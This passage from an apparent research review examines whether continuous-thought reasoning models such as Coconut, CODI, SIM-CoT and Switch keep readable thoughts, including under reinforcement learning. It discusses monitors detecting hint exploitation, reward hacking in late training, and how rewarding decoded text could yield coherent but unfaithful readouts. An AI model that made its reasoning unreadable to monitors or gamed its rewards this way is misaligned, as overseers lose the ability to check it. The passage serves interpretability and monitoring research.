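Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave a Coconut model built on GPT-2 a test problem about Carmen, who takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The correct solution (3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70) is the one used earlier to illustrate Coconut's curriculum. They applied the logit lens to each hidden state in the thinking phase.

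| Hidden state | Among the top three tokens | Part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer marker, 3, 10 | Operands of 3 × 10 |
| 2 | 30, −20, 20 | First result |
| 3 | end-of-text marker, "whereas" | None |
| 4 | answer marker, 5, 8 | Operands of 8 × 5 |
| 5 | 40, 7.0, 44 | Second result |
| 6 | answer marker, 30, end-of-text marker | First result again |
| 7 | 70, 74 | Final answer |

The answer marker is the text that Coconut writes just before its answer. The model feeds the first six hidden states back in as thoughts, but not the seventh, because the next input is the marker that ends the thinking phase.

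The operands appear one position before their product, and 30 reappears just before the final addition. This logit lens readout looks much like a written solution, but the example was chosen to show a success.

CODI's thoughts look different, alternating in one example between punctuation and an intermediate result. Shen and colleagues decoded a problem in which Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, six times as far on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total by the end of Wednesday. The written steps are 4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28 and 41 − 28 = 13. The hidden state at the start marker decodes to 24, the second, fourth and sixth thoughts to 28, and the first, third and fifth to punctuation. The model then answers 13, which is not among the top five decoded tokens at any of these positions. That makes sense because CODI's training text leaves out the last step. Shen and colleagues guess that the punctuation thoughts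 are placeholders or transitional states in a calculation that needs more than one pass.

### How often the expected steps appear

Shen and colleagues checked whether this holds beyond single examples. Among problems that CODI answered correctly, the decoded intermediate results matched the written ones 97.1% of the time for problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% for those with two and 75.0% for those with three. Any of the top five decoded tokens could count as a match.

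Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a harder test that looks for whole solutions. Their program works backwards from the answer, checking that each step's operands appear at an earlier position than its result. A number counts as present if it is among the top ten tokens. They also accepted alternative correct solutions, since many word problems have several.

In the GPT-2 Coconut model, the program found a complete solution for 65% of correctly answered problems. This rose to 93% when operands could also come from the question, which is reasonable to allow because the model can read the question at every step. CODI on GPT-2 and both CODI and Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B reached 65% to 71% with that allowance but only 8% to 17% without it, because their thoughts contain results but rarely operands.

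To check whether ten tokens per thought are enough to find solutions by chance, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions from five other problems of the same length. They found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time.

The program found a correct solution for 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. Because of this gap, reinforcement learning could raise the average readability of the thoughts just by helping the model solve more problems. A fair comparison before and after training would have to look at problems that the model gets right both times.

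Their other method works without a known solution. Suppose a thought decodes to 30, and 3 × 10 might explain it. The program changes the question so that Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, then checks whether the same thought now decodes to 40. It makes three such changes for each step. In a test on 460 problems with convenient numbers, it confirmed a full chain of steps for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when at least one of the three checks had to succeed, and for 67% when all three did. So the decoded numbers change with the question and aren't just common numbers that the lens tends to produce. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that this doesn't prove the model uses them.

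The thoughts also seem to contain more than the readable numbers. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-2 to write the kind of intermediate results that CODI's thoughts decode to, and then answer. It scored 34.0% on GSM8k, or 35.7% when it also wrote operators, while CODI scored 43.7%. A monitor that reads only the decoded numbers could therefore miss something useful, although the training methods also differ in other ways.

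CODI's thoughts appear to be readable because the model also learns to write solutions. In one variant, Shen and colleagues replaced the shared teacher with a separate, fixed one, so the model with thoughts never learned to write the steps itself. Its accuracy fell to 27.1% and its thoughts no longer decoded to anything meaningful. Adding the writing task back raised accuracy to 42.2%. This supports the earlier suggestion that thoughts stay near the vocabulary because the same weights also produce text.

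### Whether the answer depends on the decoded numbers

Patching experiments on a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B tested whether the model uses these numbers. The problems all came from templates with two intermediate results, which the logit lens showed in the third and fifth of the six thoughts. (Studies number the thoughts differently, depending on whether they count the vector from the start marker.) Replacing either thought with an average from problems with the same intermediate value left accuracy unchanged, but using an average from problems with different values lowered it. Patching a different second result into the fifth thought also changed some answers to the one implied by that result, far more often than patching in a random vector did, but the model often kept its original answer.

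The model still relies heavily on the question. When the experimenters blurred the numbers in the question by averaging over many versions of it, the model almost never answered correctly. Putting the original thoughts back raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values did equally well, so these thoughts seem to contribute mostly those values.

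Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, combined readouts and patching on a simpler task. The model receives a list of numbers. It starts with the first, then repeatedly multiplies by the next one and adds 1, keeping the remainder after division by 50:

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

Liang and Pan used CODI to train a three-layer transformer on this task. With three inputs there is one intermediate value, s₂, which was readable with the logit lens in all six thoughts, at an average probability between 36% and 71%. They then changed x₂, which made the answer wrong, and restored one hidden state at a time from the original run. Restoring the state at the start marker could recover the right answer every time. Restoring the first thought worked about 80% of the time, and the second about 70%. Restoring the later thoughts never helped, even though s₂ was readable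 there too.

The model barely uses the later thoughts when it answers, since it gets their content from somewhere else. This happened because it had more thinking steps than the task needed, not because of reinforcement learning.

### Where the readouts fall short

Fewer of the intermediate steps are readable when a task has more inputs. Liang and Pan could decode both intermediate values when there were two. With three or more, they could usually decode only the last one or two, even on tasks with 31 rounds. Allowing up to 20 thoughts didn't reliably make the missing values decodable.

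This can work because multiplication can merge different values. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, leaves only five possible results, so most of what came before no longer matters. A model can often predict the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest. If the modulus is prime, multiplying by a nonzero number never merges two values, so every earlier input still matters. With a prime modulus of 41, Liang and Pan's CODI model had an accuracy of 8.7% and no intermediate value was readable, compared with an accuracy of 91.1% for a modulus of 48. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100% on both.

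A step may therefore be missing because the model found a way to do without it, not because the thought was recoded. If reinforcement learning teaches a model better shortcuts, its thoughts will match the written solution less well, even if the lens works just as well on the remaining steps.

Tuned lenses have had mixed results on CODI. In one word problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members and then everyone recruits 2 more people, for a total of 24. The logit lens shows the intermediate results 8 and 16. A tuned lens also shows 10, which the experimenter counted as the final answer that the logit lens had missed. But the 10 might be a wrong answer that the model was going to give, or the sum of the three numbers in the question.

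Fitting the tuned lens to CODI's own thoughts worked less well than fitting it to ordinary text. The resulting lens mostly repeated the last layer's output and failed on activations from outside CODI's thinking phase. These trials were small, but they suggest that refitting a tuned lens after reinforcement learning would not reliably find recoded thoughts.

### Problems that models solve without their thoughts

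In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping test, all the continuous-thought models needed at least some of their thoughts on GSM8k. They rarely needed any on the logic puzzles in ProsQA and the similar but easier PrOntoQA. Models that wrote their reasoning in words needed 47% to 98% of it.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed all the thoughts from several GPT-2 models and measured accuracy:

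| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, no thoughts | GSM8k | GSM8k, no thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

The pause-token model, a control like the one Hao and colleagues used, never feeds a hidden state back in as input. The mixed-stage model is a Coconut model that was sometimes trained on examples from other stages of the curriculum.

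Coconut's drop from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic when its thoughts are removed is weaker evidence that the thoughts matter than it looks, because by the end of its curriculum the model always had thoughts and so had no recent practice in answering without them. The mixed-stage model, which kept seeing examples with fewer thoughts, improved when its thoughts were removed. It may have gone back to writing out its steps, which the first stage of the curriculum teaches.

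Dilgren and Wiegreffe dealt with this problem by training models that could answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after continuous thoughts, using the same weights for all three. On GSM8k, Coconut's thoughts made almost no difference compared with answering directly, lowering accuracy by 0.3 points on GPT-2 and raising it by 0.9 on Llama-3.2-1B. CODI's thoughts raised accuracy by 5.9 points on GPT-2 but lowered it by 2.4 on Llama. In a similar three-way CODI model on the same Llama base, thoughts raised accuracy by 4.9 points, so the effect of CODI's thoughts isn't settled.

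Removing thoughts shows how much a finished model relies on them, while the three-way models show whether thoughts let a model do anything it couldn't have learned to do directly. Reliance matters more for monitoring, but a model is more likely to stop relying on its thoughts during reinforcement learning if they give it only a small advantage over answering directly.

### Placeholder thoughts in larger models

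In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Coconut on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and concluded that its thoughts are uninterpretable placeholders. In one experiment, they swapped thoughts between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points on any model, and on Llama 3 8B it rose from 60.9% to 61.0%. Between 8% and 23% of answers changed. When they swapped written reasoning instead, accuracy fell by 19 to 50 points and more than half the answers changed.

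They also tried to steer the models by shifting the thoughts along a direction associated with harmful requests. This changed the response at most 10% of the time. Shifting the written reasoning changed it in 50% and 58% of cases on the two Llama models, but in only about 12% on the other two.

"Placeholder" fairly describes what these thoughts did on MMLU, but the models had little opportunity to learn to put useful content in them. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on PrOntoQA, where smaller models hardly need thoughts at all, and then tested them on unrelated questions. A swap test on arithmetic, after training on arithmetic, would better show whether model size is the problem.

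### The same patterns in models without thoughts

Aswal and colleagues also ran the usual readouts on control models that don't reason in continuous thoughts, and numbers could be decoded from those models too. Decoded numbers are therefore not enough to show that a model reasons in its continuous thoughts. Overall, the pause-token model's hidden states decoded to a correct intermediate result more often than CODI's thoughts did. A GPT-2 model trained only to write out its reasoning showed some of CODI's alternation from one step to the next, while GPT-2 with no fine-tuning showed almost nothing.

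They found the same problem on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues had seen Coconut's early thoughts spread probability over several branches of the puzzle and its later thoughts concentrate it on the right branch, and they interpreted this as a breadth-first search. The pause-token model showed the same pattern even though it feeds nothing back, while the mixed-stage model, which feeds its thoughts back, showed the opposite pattern.

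This is a serious objection to using decoded tokens as proof of how a model reasons, but it doesn't make the readouts false. A pause-token model may compute 30 at a thinking position and pass it on through attention, without ever using the final hidden state as an input. The lens then correctly shows what the model computed there, but it would be a mistake to assume that the fed-back vector carries the number. The lens could therefore show 30 both before and after reinforcement learning, even if the model had stopped meaningfully using the thought as an input.

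Aswal and colleagues think a thought can influence the answer to varying degrees. They located the directions in each thought to which the loss is most sensitive. On arithmetic, removing these directions lowered accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On ProsQA, removing the sensitive directions made no difference, but amplifying them many times over could still change answers from Coconut and the pause-token model. So a thought that the model doesn't need can still affect the answer if it is changed strongly enough. It is not yet known whether the logit lens reads these same directions, which would be useful to find out before training a model further.

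### The case that thoughts are faithful

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that thoughts are compressed but faithful encodings of the reasoning steps, rather than placeholders. Their readout evidence is fairly good. They fitted a linear map from thoughts to the hidden states of a model writing out the same steps, which raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61 over the unmapped thoughts (1 is a perfect match). Applying the output layer directly gave a token accuracy of 38%.

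The gap between raw and mapped thoughts suggests that, even before reinforcement learning, part of the content is stored in a form that differs from written text by a linear transformation. By the definitions used here, such thoughts are already partly recoded.

Their evidence that the model uses the thoughts is weaker. Deleting all of them changed only 10.7% of answers. Small edits to one early thought changed 21.5% or 24.1%, depending on the method, and Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that thoughts steer the reasoning. But the edits push the thought toward the correct answer, in one method by following the gradient of that answer's probability, so they add information that the thought may never have contained. The edit results show that the model responds to changes in a thought, but they give little evidence of what information its thoughts normally carry.

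Transplanting a full set of thoughts from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. Chang and colleagues emphasise that 48.3% of the thought transplants moved the model toward the other problem's answer, but if the alternative is a move away from it, that is no better than chance. The results are consistent with thoughts being readable and easy to influence but mostly unnecessary, which is similar to what Aswal and colleagues found.

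### SIM-CoT's supervision of each step

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, supervise each thought separately with a second language model, called the decoder. During training the decoder receives a single thought zₖ and has to write out the kth step of the solution, sₖ:

L_step = −Σₖ log p(sₖ | zₖ)

L = λ_step L_step + λ_lm L_answer

The gradient passes from the decoder through the thought into the main model. If the first step is 3 × 10 = 30, the main model has to produce a first thought that the decoder can turn back into that line. After training, developers can discard the decoder or keep it to read the thoughts.

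Wei and colleagues wanted to prevent a kind of collapse they had seen in Coconut. Accuracy generally rose as they increased the number of thoughts (each a pair of vectors) from one to four, then fell to 12.5% in a failed run with five. The thoughts in the failed run were nearly identical, with an average distance between them of 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a successful run. Their distance from the centre of the token embeddings had also grown, from 28.3 to 39.4. Supervised training can evidently produce nearly empty thoughts even without a reward.

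They also treat the disappearance of operators such as + and − from the decoded tokens as a symptom of failure. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found operators even in models that worked normally, so the absence of operators alone is probably not a good warning sign.

SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8k from 36.6% to 44.8% with GPT-2, slightly above the 42.7% for written reasoning. It improved CODI less, by 0.6 points with GPT-2, 3.4 with Llama-3.2-1B and 3.0 with Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama 3.1 8B, CODI reached 64.1%, well below the 71.7% for written reasoning.

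The decoder is an attractive readout because it produces whole equations instead of lists of tokens. But it is also a language model, so it can write a plausible equation from very little information. If reinforcement learning changed the thoughts after the decoder was trained, the decoder might return a well-formed but wrong equation where the logit lens returned obvious nonsense.

### Using decoded thoughts to monitor a model

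In their August 2026 hint experiment, Ferreira and colleagues also tested how useful the readouts are to a monitor. In each hinted question, the user suggests the correct answer. A model counts as relying on the hint if it gives the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The original CODI and SIM-CoT models didn't benefit from hints in arithmetic, so Ferreira and colleagues first fine-tuned all their models to exploit hints.

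They scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random case of reliance as more suspicious than a random case without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The text monitors were language models that Ferreira and colleagues had fine-tuned for the purpose. Average scores were approximately as follows, with GSM8k as the familiar dataset and SVAMP, another set of word problems, as the unfamiliar one:

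| What the monitor reads | GSM8k | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| CODI, answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| CODI, answer and logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| SIM-CoT, answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SIM-CoT, answer and logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| SIM-CoT, answer and decoder text | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Written reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CODI, activations at the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 |

On GSM8k, the logit-lens text closed most of the gap to written reasoning. The text probably helps because a copied answer tends to contradict the calculation before it. In the written reasoning, the answer disagreed with the last computed step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On SVAMP, the advantage of reading the thoughts nearly disappeared, so what the monitor had learned carried over poorly even to similar problems.

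SIM-CoT's closer supervision did not make it easier to monitor. On commonsense questions, its decoder collapsed, producing a line beginning with "People" for every thought. The logit lens mostly returned short, unreadable fragments, and neither readout was much better for monitoring than the answer alone. Commonsense answers also have many possible justifications, which leaves fewer contradictions for a monitor to detect.

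Ferreira and colleagues list reinforcement learning as an open question. After they fine-tuned models to exploit hints, the models' thoughts were still useful to a monitor on arithmetic, which gives a little evidence of what to expect. But the fine-tuning was supervised, and the monitors were trained on the fine-tuned models, so the result doesn't show that a monitor trained beforehand would keep working.

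### How the starting point varies

Coconut's thoughts in GPT-2 often show both operands and results, while CODI's usually show results alternating with punctuation. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a similar difference in geometry. Coconut's thoughts form well-separated groups, which the paper attributes to the curriculum. CODI's thoughts are more diffuse and move back and forth between two regions before the answer. These regions may well correspond to numbers and punctuation, though this is a guess. SIM-CoT makes both methods more stable from one thought to the next.

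Readability depends on the task at least as much as on the method. Short arithmetic problems give the clearest readouts and the best evidence that models use their thoughts. On ProsQA, comparing thoughts before and after reinforcement learning would show little, because the models barely rely on their thoughts even before it. The chess model that Kshirsagar tested, discussed later, needs its own baseline.

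Model size affects Coconut more than CODI. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Llama-3.2-1B, the share of Coconut's solutions that they could verify fell by up to 49 percentage points. CODI's share changed by at most 8 points. But the Llama version of CODI spreads its probability over many more tokens. For a typical problem, the top ten tokens covered at least 90% of the probability in the other three models, while in this one it took the top 5,000. The number it favors still tends to rank first, so the lens works, but the margin is smaller than in GPT-2. A modest change in the thoughts during reinforcement learning could push the right number down the list.

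## Before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics: the Switch experiments

Switch is the closest thing in mathematics to a direct test of whether hidden-state thoughts stay readable after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to use such thoughts, then trained it further with GRPO. Their measurements before and after GRPO cover when the model starts using these thoughts, not what the thoughts contain. They also briefly tried the logit lens on the thoughts, but published no comparison of its results before and after GRPO.

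### How Switch combines text and thoughts

Coconut and CODI replace the whole written solution with a few continuous thoughts. Switch, which is built on Qwen3-8B, replaces only parts of it. The model writes ordinary text until it generates a token that opens a latent block. Inside the block, each last hidden state becomes the next input, as in Coconut. Another token closes the block, and the model returns to ordinary text.

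Yang and colleagues trained the model in three phases. First, they took written solutions to mathematics problems, put the opening and closing tokens around the stretches where the base model was least certain of the next token, and trained the model to reproduce the marked-up solutions. Second, they replaced the text inside the blocks with thoughts, adding two per block at each stage, up to 16. Converting every block at once worked better than converting them one at a time. Yang and colleagues suspect that with only one block converted, the model could predict the rest of the text without learning to use its thoughts.

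The third phase was GRPO, with five attempts per problem. The model samples its written text and the opening and closing tokens, so GRPO can use their probabilities, and it skips the thoughts. The reward is mostly for a correct answer, with smaller amounts for pairing the opening and closing tokens properly and for using a latent block in a correct solution. No part of the reward depends on whether the thoughts are readable.

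Switch still does most of its reasoning in words. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the best Switch model wrote an average of 1,721 tokens per problem, while Coconut and CODI models trained on the same base wrote about 10. Switch scored 79.3%, compared with 46.6% for Coconut and 48.3% for CODI, but a model that wrote out all its reasoning scored 80.6%. Switch's lead over Coconut is therefore little evidence that its continuous thoughts are better.

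The latent blocks are also short. Correct solutions that used them averaged 1.86 blocks and 7.43 thoughts, or about four thoughts per block, which is the minimum that Yang and colleagues' program enforces.

### The decision to open a latent block

Yang and colleagues measured how likely the model was to open a block where their mark-up put one, and compared this with the likelihood at random places in the text. They also trained a linear probe to predict from a hidden state whether the next token would open a block.

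| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening token at marked places | 0.847 | 0.480 |
| Average rank of the opening token at marked places | 1.13 | 1.68 |
| Probability of the opening token at random places | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Probe accuracy at the last layer | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| Share of problems with at least one latent block | 81% | 58% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to open a block, but it still distinguished sharply between marked places and the rest of the text. One token past a marked place, the probability of opening a block was about two in a million in both models. The probe's accuracy hardly changed in earlier layers. At the eighth layer from the end, for example, it was 74.6% before reinforcement learning and 74.8% after.

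The probability and the probe both use the hidden state of the text just before a block would start, and the last row only counts blocks. None of these numbers measures the content of a thought, so reinforcement learning could have made every thought unreadable without changing the numbers. A similar probe trained to predict an intermediate result from a thought would have been more informative.

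The fall from 81% to 58% may not reflect how useful the thoughts were. The main text describes the reward for latent blocks as a bonus for correct answers that use one, but the appendix's formula also subtracts the bonus when such an answer is wrong. Under that formula, before any weighting, opening a block earns an average of 2p − 1, where p is the chance of answering correctly. That average is +0.8 when p is 90% and −0.4 when p is 30%. The model could therefore earn more by opening blocks on easy problems and avoiding them on hard ones, even if the thoughts did nothing.

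### The logit lens inside a block

At each of the four thinking steps, the logit lens ranks the closing token first and gives it over 99% of the probability on average, whether or not the model goes on to answer correctly. The tokens ranked below it vary more at the first step and seem related to the problem. On a trigonometry problem, they included "inverse", "arc" and "angle".

The closing token dominates because the curriculum trained the model to predict it from the last hidden state in the block, so that state came to decode as the closing token. As the blocks grew, the last state moved from the second thinking position to the fourth and then the sixth, so several positions received this training directly. Yang and colleagues also give the curriculum as the reason the model is always ready to leave the block.

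In correct solutions, the closing token had an average probability of 99.98% at the first step, which left 0.02% for the rest of the vocabulary. The order of the remaining tokens can still be informative. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, by contrast, the expected number was often the most probable token or close to it.

"Inverse" and "angle" can also name the subject of a problem rather than a step in solving it. In a trigonometry problem, they might rank near the top of the list at many positions, including ones where the model does no reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked how often they could find the solution to a different problem in a model's thoughts. A comparable check here would count how often "angle" appears when the problem has nothing to do with angles. Yang and colleagues report no such check, but they describe the reading as qualitative and caution against treating it as a faithful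 reconstruction of the reasoning. Kshirsagar, whose chess experiments the next section covers, objects that the reading is uncalibrated.

On this evidence, Switch's thoughts align only weakly with tokens, at best. Reinforcement learning may not be responsible, since the curriculum alone could have produced the same result. Applying the same lens to the model at the end of the curriculum, on the same problems, would test this.

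Some of what this comparison needs is already public. LARK-Lab's *SWITCH Phase3 GRPO LoRA Qwen3 8B* provides the model after reinforcement learning and names a script for repeating the analysis, but the comparison also needs the model from the end of the curriculum. It also requires Switch's own inference code, because standard text-generation code treats a thought as an ordinary token and never feeds the hidden state back in. The release notes give the probe accuracy as 91.9%, which is the figure the paper reports from before reinforcement learning.

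### Zeroed, random and skipped thoughts

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model's accuracy depends on its continuous thoughts. They replaced each hidden state fed back inside a latent block with zeros or with a random vector of the same length, or they skipped the block. They focused on a diagnostic subset of problems that the unmodified model had solved using at least one latent block, so its accuracy on them was 100% by construction.

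| Change to the latent block | Accuracy on the diagnostic subset | Accuracy on all tested problems |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 33.3% | 42% |
| Block skipped | 81.0% | 70% |
| Random vector of the same length | 90.5% | 72% |

They conclude that the thoughts are important and that the answer depends on the specific hidden state. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the model still solved nine out of ten problems when random vectors replaced the thoughts. Each random vector had the same length as the thought it replaced, but in a space with thousands of dimensions the two are almost at right angles, so the replacement kept practically none of the original content.

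Yang and colleagues suggest that a random vector preserves the "local geometry" that zeros destroy. That may explain why the model keeps working with a random vector, but it would mean that the model needs an input of a normal size, not the information in its own thought. The collapse with zeros is consistent with this, because an all-zero input is so unlike the model's usual inputs.

The diagnostic subset was probably small. Yang and colleagues don't give its size, but the three accuracies are exactly what 7, 17 and 19 correct answers out of 21 would give, and the accuracies on all tested problems would fit a sample of 50. If the subset had 21 problems, skipping the block led to four more wrong answers and random vectors led to two. Yang and colleagues point out that skipping lowers accuracy twice as much as noise does, but a difference of two problems is weak evidence. The drop to 7 out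 of 21 with zeros is too large to be due to chance.

Selecting problems that the model had already solved also makes any change look harmful, because accuracy can only fall from 100%. On all tested problems, skipping the blocks changed 26% of the answers, but accuracy was still 70%. For comparison, the step-800 checkpoint used in this analysis scored 72.6% on the full benchmark. Some of the changes may have corrected wrong answers.

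If skipping the thoughts really is worse than replacing them with noise, the extra positions may matter more than the vectors. Even with a random input, the model could compute something useful at a thinking position and pass it on through attention, as a pause-token model can. To test this, one could replace the thoughts with a fixed vector, or with thoughts from another problem, and compare the results with skipping.

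Yang and colleagues locate the useful computation in the first step after the model enters a block, and they credit the four-step minimum with protecting it. As evidence, they note that accuracy before reinforcement learning was 53.0% without the minimum and 70.0% with it. But these figures come from different stages of the curriculum, the eighth and the sixth respectively, so the minimum isn't the only difference. A block with no minimum also still includes the first step, where they say the useful computation happens.

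The content of the thoughts thus seems to matter little on most of these problems. The thoughts are probably empty or bypassed, but the random-vector test can't distinguish the two. It also can't show whether reinforcement learning caused either state, because Yang and colleagues appear to have run these tests only after that training.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The abstract describes Switch's version of GRPO as sending gradients through the latent computation, but the appendix shows that the program blocks them at the thoughts. The limitations section is consistent with the appendix and attributes the form of the thoughts mainly to the curriculum.

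This makes Switch a fairly easy test of whether thoughts stay readable. Even if Yang and colleagues had found the thoughts equally readable before and after reinforcement learning, the result might not apply to methods in which the reward acts on the thoughts themselves.

The accuracy gain is also smaller than it first appears. Yang and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with a gain of 12.6 points, from 66.7% to 79.3%, on problems where the model used a latent block. The 66.7% is from the run they logged in full and covers only those problems. The 79.3% is from a different and stronger run, and the main results give it as that run's accuracy on all of MATH-500. The fully logged run allows a proper comparison:

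| Checkpoint | Accuracy, all problems | Accuracy, problems with a latent block | Share of problems with a block | Average written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 70.0% | 66.7% | 81% | 1,433 |
| Step 200 | 78.0% | 74.6% | 67% | 1,609 |
| Step 600 | 75.0% | 66.1% | 62% | 1,753 |
| Step 800 | 72.6% | 67.8% | 58% | 1,919 |

By step 800, the checkpoint that Yang and colleagues analysed, accuracy had risen by 2.6 points overall and by 1.1 points on problems with a latent block. The overall gain is 13 problems out of 500 and could be chance. The eight-point gain at step 200 is less likely to be chance, but most of it disappeared with further training.

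Yang and colleagues interpret the falling use of latent blocks as the model learning to pick the problems where thinking in vectors helps. If that were the main change, accuracy on the problems where it uses blocks should have risen clearly by step 800. Accuracy on problems where the model opened no block, calculated from the table, fell from about 84% before reinforcement learning to about 79% at step 800. At both points, the model was more accurate on these problems than on those where it opened a block, perhaps because it tends to open blocks on harder problems.

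Written solutions to the test problems became a third longer over the same period. Reinforcement learning may therefore have moved some of the reasoning from the thoughts into readable text. However, 18.4% of the outputs at step 800 hit the length limit, so some of the extra text was probably unproductive. During training, which used different sampling settings, the written output became shorter.

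### The late phase of training

Training continued to step 1,964. After about step 1,200, the model began opening latent blocks on every problem, and the average number of blocks per problem rose from about 1 to about 13. The extra blocks didn't produce more correct answers, and the average reward gradually fell.

Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but that term usually means that a model finds an unintended way to score higher, and here the score fell. The usage bonus doesn't explain the surge either, because it is no larger for 13 blocks than for one. An unstable policy seems just as likely an explanation. The KL penalty would have done little to stop it, since the penalty covers only the change from one step to the next.

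This late model would be more worrying for monitoring than the one at step 800, because 13 blocks of at least four thoughts each make more than 50 thoughts per problem. The outcome reward did not prevent this. Yang and colleagues analysed only the earlier checkpoint, so nothing is known about what the later model's thoughts contained. Comparing the two checkpoints would show whether readability changes when a model starts to use its thoughts much more.

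### Thoughts rewarded for decoding well

*Beyond Imitation* appears to be the only other work in mathematics that translates Coconut-style thoughts into words before and after GRPO. Its method, ATP-Latent, starts with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a Coconut curriculum. As in SIM-CoT, a second language model is trained to turn each pair of thoughts into a written step. ATP-Latent also samples each thought from a Gaussian whose mean and spread the model predicts, which provides a probability for GRPO to use.

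The reward depends partly on the decoded text:

reward = (1 + 0.1 × coherence) × correct + 0.5 × format

"Correct" and "format" are each 0 or 1. Coherence is the share of decoded equations whose result reappears as an operand in another equation or in the answer. For the problem about Carmen's puzzles, thoughts that decode to 3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70 have a coherence of 1, because the model uses both products in the sum and gives 70 as the answer. With a correct, well-formatted answer, the reward is 1.6, but it would be 1.5 if none of the decoded results reappeared.

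GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so even this small bonus can have a large effect. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are correct, two with a coherence of 1 and two with a coherence of 0. The rewards are 1.6, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as for two correct and two wrong answers under a plain outcome reward. So once the model reliably solves a problem, the training signal from that problem comes entirely from how the model's thoughts decode.

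Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 40.0% to 42.3%. The thoughts could still be decoded afterwards, and in the published examples the steps fitted together better than before. *Beyond Imitation* also decoded the thoughts from 64 runs on the same problem and found that the steps followed a wider variety of valid solutions after reinforcement learning.

That is encouraging, but the evidence consists of examples. *Beyond Imitation* gives no overall figure for how often the decoded steps were right before and after training. The coherence score doesn't measure this either, because it doesn't compare the steps with the question. Thoughts that decode to 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 68 = 70 would also score 1 on Carmen's problem, although they are unrelated to its crosswords and sudokus.

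Rewarding the decoded text also makes that text less trustworthy as a readout. Training reinforces any change that makes the decoder write connected equations, whether or not they describe how the model reached the answer. *Beyond Imitation* rewards coherence to discourage the model from answering without using its thoughts, but a model could do that and still produce coherent thoughts. Swapping thoughts between problems would show whether this happens, but the paper doesn't include that test.

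One of its ablations comes much closer to testing whether thoughts stay readable under an outcome reward, because it removes coherence from the reward and leaves only correctness and format. This version was less accurate than the full method. The researchers don't report what its thoughts decoded to, so we don't know whether the decoder still works when nothing rewards the model for keeping its thoughts decodable.

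### Training only the vectors

In Switch, the reward changes the model but never acts on the thoughts directly. *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) instead freezes the language model and trains a small encoder to produce the thoughts. The encoder reads the model's hidden states and outputs 16 vectors, which go between the question and the written solution. It first learns to produce vectors that affect the model's predictions the way the early written steps would. Group-relative reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers. Since the language model can't change, any improvement has to come through the vectors.

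A separate network produces these continuous thoughts, so they aren't hidden-state thoughts in the Coconut sense. The results still show that a reward can be used to train continuous reasoning without removing its useful content. On Llama-3.2-3B, Tire and colleagues compared their encoder with a set of 16 learned vectors that were the same for every question. The encoder's lead on science benchmarks was 9.2 points before reinforcement learning and 9.0 after, while its lead on commonsense benchmarks grew from 4.4 to 13.1 points. On these benchmarks, the encoder's vectors evidently still carried useful information about the particular question. In mathematics, the lead was under half a point both before and after.

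A swap test suggests that the vectors' content can matter in mathematics too. Giving Llama 3.1 8B another question's vectors lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 84.4% to 70.9%, slightly below the 72.3% it scored with no vectors. This effect is much stronger than that of random vectors in Switch, but Tire and colleagues tested only the encoder from before reinforcement learning.

The Switch paper doesn't translate the vectors into tokens before or after reinforcement learning, and it lists as a limitation that the vectors can't be directly interpreted as the steps they replace. Its design would suit a before-and-after readout particularly well because the frozen model keeps the same embeddings and output layer throughout. If a readout stopped working, it would have to be because the vectors had changed.

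## Before and after reinforcement learning in chess: the same thoughts measured twice

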